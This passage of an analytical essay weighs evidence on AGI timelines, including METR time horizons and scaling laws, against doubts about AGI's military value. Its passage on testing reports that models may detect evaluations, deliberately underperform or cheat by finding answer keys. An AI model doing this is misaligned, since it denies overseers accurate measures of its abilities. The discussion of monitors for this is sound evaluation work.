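Nobody has used an AGI yet, so forecasters judge whether one is near mostly by measuring how fast AI is improving. SDI's critics had no similar measure of progress on the shield as a whole that outsiders could check every few months.

### Error and computing power

A language model learns by guessing the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Researchers score the guesses with a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the computing power, C, that goes into training:

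loss ≈ k × C^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their formula also includes a minimum loss, because nobody can predict every next word.

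These are small returns for a lot of money, but they are regular enough for engineers to plan with. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The builders of expert systems in the 1980s could not make similar predictions, because faster computers did not produce better rules.

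Nobody can tell from a model's loss what it will be able to do, though, and OpenAI said in the same report that some abilities were still hard to predict. Much recent progress also comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and gets a reward for right answers, and Kaplan's formula doesn't cover that. Scaling laws are good evidence that prediction will keep improving as long as companies can pay for more computing power. Expecting AGI on that basis also requires an assumption about which abilities better prediction will bring.

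### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in units of human work. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the average of the successful times as the task's length. Then it runs each AI model on each task six times. The 50 percent time horizon, which METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task that the model is likely to complete half the time. If t is the length of a task and H is the horizon, the curve that METR fits has this form:

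chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

When the task length t equals the model's horizon H, the chance of success is one half. The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would complete 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task may take one of them a couple of hours. The people METR hires start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee would, and someone familiar with it would finish sooner. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,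 it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown exponentially. If it doubles every d days, then after n days it is

H × 2^(n ÷ d)

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article that gives a more recent doubling time of four months.

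According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the longest horizon METR had measured by early 2026 was 12 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 doublings, and reaching a year, about 2,000 hours, would take 7.4. The table starts from 12 hours in late February 2026 and assumes that only the doubling time changes.

| Horizon doubles every | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
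|---|---|---|
| 120 days | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 135 days | July 2027 | November 2028 |
| 185 days | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| 210 days | April 2028 | May 2030 |

The same arithmetic puts the horizon in early December 2026 at somewhere between 31 and 63 hours. This is hard to verify, because METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already said in January that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In November its staff published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update's title includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

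An outside reanalysis suggests that the trend's growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the calculation without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by five to eight months.

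*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that a two-minute task is nearly as hard for an AI as a 30-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A growth rate that includes the easier stretch is probably too high. Above 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes, so this matters less for a forecast that starts at 12 hours.

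### What models could do by late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at that pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days. A point on the index doesn't correspond to any amount of work, so the index is much less useful for judging the distance to AGI than for comparing rates of progress.

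Mathematics gives cleaner evidence, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found in work with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. A counterexample is such a map that sends two different points to the same place, which a computer can confirm almost at once. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample was quick to verify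 but unlikely to be found by brute force.

Checking also caught mistakes. On October 6 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By contrast, GAO took about ten years to establish what had happened in the Army's interceptor tests of 1983 and 1984.

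Figures on everyday research work are rougher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks from its own researchers without human help. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, which would mean that the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

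That inference depends on the tasks staying the same kind. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. People who learn which tasks an agent does well will give it more of those, and its success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same.

The success rate also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers, interviewed for the same report, still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

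METR has begun to measure by experiment how much AI helps people. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. As in the Air Force's test of Link 16, only one thing differed between the groups. But this was one small trial on one task, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

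### Who gets to run the test

Anyone with an account can run the same test on a released model a hundred times, change the questions, and publish the results. Rival companies, university researchers and critics all do this, and the developer can't easily stop them. Only a war could show whether a missile shield or a networked army worked, and SDI was never tested in one. If AI progress had stalled in 2026, people outside the companies would have found out within months.

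Parts of the defense programs were measured. In 1987 physicists used measurements of laser power to expose the gap in SDI's plans, and the Air Force measured the benefit of Link 16. But nobody could test the whole system against an enemy who was trying to beat it, which was Parnas's complaint about the shield's software.

Some claims about AI are easy to test on the whole system. An AI that is said to write programs or prove theorems can be asked to do it, and a failure does little harm. AGI in METR's sense would have to carry out projects lasting several months in nearly every kind of office work. Companies can test that too, a bit at a time, and see where it fails. A claim that AGI would make an enemy's arsenal obsolete can't be tested this way, because the enemy is part of the system and nobody can run a trial with the enemy taking part.

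The other limit is that outsiders can freely test only what a company has released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far to get around this limit. Anthropic gave METR wide access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI's own help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

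Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR is more credible than the SDI officials who judged their own tests, since it does not sell models and said openly what kind of evidence was missing. Still, the strongest current claim about AI progress is harder for the public to check than most other claims about AI. The blogger Mowshowitz finds the assessment convincing, but concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that on public models alone one could argue for a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

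Some company measures are even weaker. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The calculation relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

### What the tests can miss

Lindsay thinks exponential forecasts such as *AI 2027* create an "illusion of precision". They look scientific, he argues, but rest on dubious assumptions, and their exact-looking numbers help people who already have a motive to exaggerate. He adds that politicians and officials often misuse quantitative data in national security. The Air Force's count of destroyed trucks in Laos is a good example.

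He is right about dates, because a horizon uncertain by a factor of 2.3 can't support a forecast that names a month. His objection has much less force against the direction and rough speed of the trend, which held up in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Forecasters have also had to correct themselves in public, in both directions. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9.

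Contamination can also inflate benchmark scores. If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have trained on them, and its score then reflects memory as well as skill. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems to match a popular test. Some models scored up to about 8 percent lower on the new problems, though the best models showed little sign of having memorized the old ones. METR keeps many of its tasks private to avoid contamination. Contamination can't explain the results in mathematics, because a model that disproves an open conjecture had no answer to memorize.

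Evidence from field use is a bigger problem for the optimists. The writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations from benchmarks with the internal figures OpenAI and Google report in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). At an 80 percent success rate, the task length implied by the benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By his calculation, the gap was also growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

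Naam's benchmark numbers are partly estimates, since METR has no reliable measurements that high and he converted scores on Epoch's index into horizons. But OpenAI's November figures support the same conclusion at 50 percent success. The doubling formula puts the horizon at 31 hours or more by December, while OpenAI's agents were finishing slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. METR has similarly found that its agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check on it.

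In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

A newer difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that capable models may "moderate their performance" on evaluations, and it has improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. In the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated than earlier models had.

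A model that cheats, say by finding the answer key, looks more capable than it is, which is why METR has people review suspicious runs before it publishes a result, while a model that holds back looks less capable. Because misbehavior can distort scores in either direction, this objection doesn't particularly support skepticism. It does weaken the contrast with Igloo White, whose sensors the North Vietnamese fooled with tape recordings, because testers can no longer safely assume that a model isn't influencing its own results.

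The most important objection for AGI is that AI may improve mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and most coding. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a new direction for research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that people can verify and on open-ended tasks. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

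In tests covered by METR's November update, its researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

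An advocate can fairly answer that these results come from one autumn, and that tasks which looked hopelessly open-ended a few years ago, such as writing a clear summary, no longer do. But progress is fast, and the evidence for it good, mainly on tasks that are easy to check. Progress seems slower on tasks that are hard to check, and the evidence there is also worse. The charts that persuade people therefore mostly show easily checked work, while the office jobs that AGI would have to do contain plenty of both kinds.

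### 2027 or 2047

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The update's contributors all now think that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

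In April and May of the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) when an AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that such an AI comes this century.

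Different definitions can't fully explain the twenty-year gap. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, the harder of the two milestones, and the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds by the end of 2027. The panel also answered about six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which is the AI Futures Project's main new evidence. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

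Most of the disagreement is about how the trend will continue, which can't be determined from the trend so far. METR found that an exponential fits its data better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It didn't fit an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because there was no sign yet of a slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. Every forecaster therefore has to assume a future growth rate, and modest differences in that assumption change the predicted date a lot. The table shows when the 12-hour horizon of early 2026 would reach a year of work under five assumptions.

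| Assumption | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|
| Doubling starts at 120 days, and each one takes 10% less time than the last | December 2027 |
| Doubling always takes 120 days | July 2028 |
| Doubling starts at 120 days, and each one takes 10% longer than the last | June 2029 |
| Doubling always takes 210 days | May 2030 |
| Doubling always takes 210 days, and real work needs a horizon 33 times longer | April 2033 |

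The first row is close to the AI Futures Project's view. The reason to expect ever-shorter doublings is that AI now helps to build AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains what doubling the pace of progress would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing as before, the algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If the algorithms contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

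Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that with the same computers, progress is proportional to the square root of labor. Tripling the pace would then take nine times as much labor. Her own estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times as much, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally say they get about twelve times as much done. Such self-reports are poor evidence. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

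Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration keeps feeding on itself. But in her own model, a tenfold increase in labor only doubles progress, because computing power for experiments also limits research. If labor matters less than she assumes, adding more of it will speed up progress even less. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Mowshowitz says that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

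Even the last row of the table, which takes the slowest doubling time and adds the five extra doublings that Naam's gap implies, ends in 2033, well before 2047. So a person who agrees with the median superforecaster must think either that the trend will slow sharply, perhaps because companies can't keep paying for more computing power, or that most office work doesn't follow it at all. The second belief is reasonable, because METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and the panel's milestone isn't met until AI can handle the slowest occupation to automate. The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that AI will first automate AI research and that the resulting AI will then master everything else. The two sides disagree mainly about whether skill at AI research carries over like that, and no benchmark yet measures it.

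Older surveys are less helpful than they seem. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, March 2025) cites a poll of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher who expected some new method to yield AGI by 2030 could still have been in the 76 percent.

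The forecasts also differ in how soon anyone could show them to be wrong. If no AI can replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will have been too early, unless companies have deliberately slowed down. The panel's median dates could turn out to be too late at any time, but until the middle of the century nobody can show that they were too early.

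## Would AGI change war as much as its advocates say?

Advocates of AGI expect the first country that has it to gain a decisive military lead. Even if the shorter forecasts are right and AGI arrives within a few years, charts of AI progress can't show whether it would have this effect, which also depends on enemies, factories and governments.

### How AGI is supposed to win

Advocates usually mention cyberattack first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another of the *Situational Awareness* essays, Aschenbrenner predicts superhuman hacking that could shut down an opponent's armed forces. Jim Mitre of RAND made a more modest claim in his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers.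 He thought such a model could seriously upset the balance between cyber offense and defense.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a country with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival fired them. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles, and millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

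In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, imagines AI agents commanding thousands of swarms at machine speed, each with thousands of drones. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 drones attacking its first target, an agent immediately reassigns some of the rest. The AI also studies what worked and rewrites itself, so that by the end of the first day it may fight ten times better. Officers would write down their intentions beforehand, perhaps in tens of thousands of pages, and leave the machines to fight. Lacey thinks a side that pauses for human decisions will lose.

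Aschenbrenner's broadest claim is that billions of automated scientists and engineers will make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

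A lead of years is more likely than a lead of months to produce a 20- to 30-year technology gap. If the leader makes ten years' worth of progress every year while its rival continues at the normal pace, the gap grows by nine years' worth of progress annually and reaches 20 to 30 years after roughly 2.2 to 3.3 years. A six-month lead would create a gap of four and a half years. To create a 20-year gap in six months, the leader's research would have to run about 41 times as fast as normal, and its factories would still have to turn the designs into weapons. The Gulf War comparison also leaves out the Iraqi army's mistakes, without which Biddle thinks the result would not have been so lopsided.

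### Gambles and supplies

Weisiger thinks a better mind could choose better gambles in war but could not make them certain to succeed. His example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans led the Allies to expect the main attack in the Low Countries and sent their tanks through the Ardennes. If the French and British generals had understood this sooner and moved forces there, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the same plan or a better one, but it could not have been sure that the Allies would react slowly.

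An enemy's random choices would limit what an AGI can predict more than what it can do. Suppose an attacker can use a northern or a southern road, and the defender can block only one. If the attacker tosses a coin in private, no defender will guess right more than half the time. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the same point about coin tosses in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An AGI cannot know the result, he writes, at least until the order goes out. But once the troops start moving, the side with better sensors and faster decisions has an advantage, and with enough drones it could block both roads.

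Weisiger thinks cyberattack is where AGI could most plausibly do much better than people. But he sees no reliable way for an AGI to reach air-gapped systems, which their owners have cut off from outside networks. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable the country.

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, was once responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid. He was answering the fear that AI will seize power by itself, but his argument applies just as well to an enemy's AGI. His point is less reassuring about the fuel deliveries, spare parts and orders that helicopters need, because many of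 these depend on networks. Fearon concedes that a country could gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least for a while, if it could disable an enemy's command systems while keeping its own clean, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

Supplies are another limit. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would have to replace its equipment constantly. In Lacey's scenario, the enemy destroys the first few million drones and another few million follow. Even at two million drones each, the two waves would equal six months of Ukraine's output, which Lacey puts at eight million a year.

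Aschenbrenner thinks automated factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year, a six-month head start would give a country about 14 percent more output than it would otherwise have. That advantage would become overwhelming over a decade, but it would not decide a war in the first year.

The last limit Weisiger describes is political. The United States had plenty of force in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. He suspects that AGI could make occupation harder, since people who think a message is enemy AI propaganda may resist more stubbornly. He accepts that AGI would bring real military gains, and he expects it to widen the gap between modern armies and less advanced ones. But he and Fearon both think it would strengthen defenders. Fearon's reason is that attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors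 and weapons make them easier targets.

### A strike nobody could rehearse

Fearon writes mainly about nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet invading it would be extremely dangerous because one of its weapons might reach a city. To remove that protection, a country with AGI would need an almost perfect defense or a "disarming strike" that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

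A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment, and thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others. The last column of the table gives how many successes in a row the attacker would have to see to be 95 percent confident of having at least the chance in the first column.

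| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance that none of the 200 survives | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 82% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 98% | About 30,000 |

Nobody can run even one trial strike against another country's nuclear weapons, let alone 3,000. Some parts of the plan are easier to practice. The US Navy secretly followed Soviet submarines during the Cold War, for example, and an AGI could also look for submarines in peacetime. But the enemy could change the problem by adding decoys or keeping more bombers in the air. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about "transparent oceans" could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. He accepts that AGI might improve the simulations, but nobody could tell whether they were right without comparing them to a real strike.

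Parnas objected that the first full test of SDI's software would be a nuclear war, so nobody could know beforehand that the system would work. Fearon's argument has the same form, but it is a more useful guide to what governments would do, because a country considering a disarming strike can decide not to try, while a country under attack has to use whatever shield it has.

But leaders sometimes act without good evidence. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to fire. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that decisions depend on what leaders believe AGI can do. A government that thought AGI would soon let its rival disarm it in a strike might attack first, even if AGI could do no such thing.

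The argument also addresses only part of the claim about AGI's effect on war. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power may not risk one of its own cities to defend a distant ally. In Fearon's own example, AGI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He thinks the United States could protect those forces by moving and hiding them, but it might not have enough time. If China took Taiwan this way, the advocates could fairly say that AI had changed the balance of power, even with every nuclear arsenal intact.

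### The last move

The "fallacy of the last move" is the belief that an enemy will have no answer to a new weapon. Lin's main example is MIRV, the missile with several separately aimed warheads. American officials saw it as an answer to the growing number of Soviet missiles and to Soviet missile defenses. They assumed that nobody else could make warheads so small for a generation. The Soviet Union began deploying its own about five years later.

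The new multi-warhead missiles made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and it takes two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys only about 500. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with about 200. Lin thinks the United States has worried about this ever since. He suggests that people fall for the idea of a last move partly because it is comforting to see a clear end to the contest and not have to work out what the enemy will do.

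An AGI advocate can answer that MIRV was a single invention, whereas AGI would keep producing new ones. If a rival needs five years to copy a weapon and the leader builds a better one every year, the rival never catches up. This is a good reply as long as the rival has no AGI of its own. But Aschenbrenner himself expects China to be able to steal the key methods, or even a finished model, unless American laboratories become far more secure. If he is right, the lead could be short, and both sides would soon be inventing weapons at the same speed.

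### An aid to commanders

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, doubts that AI will take over command. *AI At War* (King 2023) describes AI as a new form of military intelligence, a better way of seeing "the other side of the hill". Software sorts through more information than any staff could read, and officers decide how to act on it. King points out that Google and Amazon, the leading data companies, use algorithms to understand their markets but leave strategy to their managers.

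King (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AI, Automation, and War*, a book for which he conducted 126 interviews. He finds that the armed forces have used AI mainly to process information, and that civilian engineers are moving into military headquarters to make it work. He expects both trends to continue.

His evidence is good on how armies have used AI so far, but much weaker on what they would do with AGI. In 2023 he wrote that the tiniest change in its surroundings could make machine learning useless, which does not fairly describe today's best models. AGI would also, by definition, match a commander's reasoning. A writer in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, makes this objection, arguing that the human mind is "made of meat" and that military researchers should assume human intuition has no built-in advantage over AI.

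King could still be right for a different reason. Commanders also choose which risks are worth taking and answer for the results, which is close to what Lindsay means by judgment. A government might keep those jobs for people however well the machine reasons. One reason to do so is an experiment that John Arquilla, a longtime defense analyst, describes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. He reports that Kenneth Payne had three AI models play out 21 simulated crises, and that 95 percent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. No lives depended on those choices, and different instructions might have produced calmer play. But few presidents would let an AI manage a real crisis after seeing that result.

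King and Lacey therefore disagree about whether the side that keeps people in charge would lose, which is an empirical question. Lacey doesn't claim that machine command would settle a war. He expects losses so heavy that both sides could run out of drones and missiles before either won, and he accepts that the loser of the first battle might refuse to give up. Soldiers would then have to fight on the ground. He also admits that AGI systems may collapse in situations outside their training.

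### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. American officers used Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, to pick and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said AI let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*.

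According to an official cited in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before AI, 1,000 with image recognition, and 5,000 once Claude was added. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

If these figures are right, the software could handle almost 15 times as many targets as the forces struck on an average day. Choosing targets was no longer the main limit, so other things, such as the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets, must have mattered more. FDD's *Iran, AI, and the Death of Traditional Warfare* (2026), a podcast from a hawkish Washington think tank, discusses munitions shortages in the war, which Weisiger's argument about supplies would predict.

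Steckler concludes that the faster and larger strikes "neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights". He compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in Vietnam, a famously poor measure of success.

Arquilla, writing in Noema in August, is harsher. He says the bombing "clearly failed to cow Tehran into submission", as most attempts to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland have failed. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany and still lost. He probably understates what bombing did to the Iraqi army in 1991, but his main point doesn't depend on that case. AI sped up bombing, which has seldom won wars by itself.

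Speed also had a drawback. On the first day, an airstrike hit a school in Minab, next to a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Arquilla says 150 people died, and Steckler says more than 175. The strike is under formal investigation. Arquilla attributes it to data from before the school opened, which a person approved without checking newer satellite images. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each would get less than three minutes of attention, but this assumes a single reviewer, and many officers must have worked at once. Still, Kane and Chaudhry warn that people tend to defer to a fluent machine that supplies exact coordinates, and that the Pentagon has done too little to test these tools.

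Iran could not match American targeting, but it could attack the computers and people behind AI. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026), it struck AI infrastructure in the Gulf states and threatened American AI companies' offices and staff. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), Feldstein considers the war unique in the scale of both its asymmetric fighting and its use of AI.

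The campaign is only one case, and nobody knows how it would have gone without AI. Its aims may also have been impossible to achieve by bombing. Charles Ferguson interprets it in nearly the opposite way in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026). He thinks AI strongly favors major powers over small ones but puts old-fashioned armed forces at a disadvantage, and that the failure in Iran showed how obsolete the American military has become.

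AI has done more in small tasks on the battlefield. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of those ranges, a unit would now send one or two drones for each one that arrives, down from about seven. Arquilla has no faith in AI-guided bombing campaigns, but he thinks drones that finish an attack without their pilots are close to a turning point.

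### Would AGI escape these limits?

Lacey calls the tools used in Iran narrow AI and expects them to look quaint beside AGI. He is right that the campaign didn't test AGI, but it did test the idea that hitting far more targets much faster would make a government give in. If AGI were to win wars in some other way, its advocates would have to explain how.

The advocates' best case is that AGI would change war through research, including on ways to defeat countermeasures that the enemy has not yet built. But turning an idea into a working weapon takes time. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for drone swarms would need factories and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

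People can already develop simple weapons quickly. Steckler describes LUCAS, an American attack drone that went from a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to combat less than a year later. Its maker, which may have had only 15 employees, copied it from an Iranian drone. If AI research is going to transform war, militaries should be able to field much more original weapons than LUCAS in the same time or less.

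Advocates also argue that past disappointments came from human organizations, which AGI could replace or repair. These organizations do have many problems; the Army, for example, took twelve years to change its fitness test. Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, including technical problems, politics, testing and human oversight, and considers how a major war would affect them. He expects the political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall quickly, followed by those from military culture. He does not expect a war to provide parts that the United States cannot yet make, and says it would still be hard to fit new systems into a huge force, however urgent the need.

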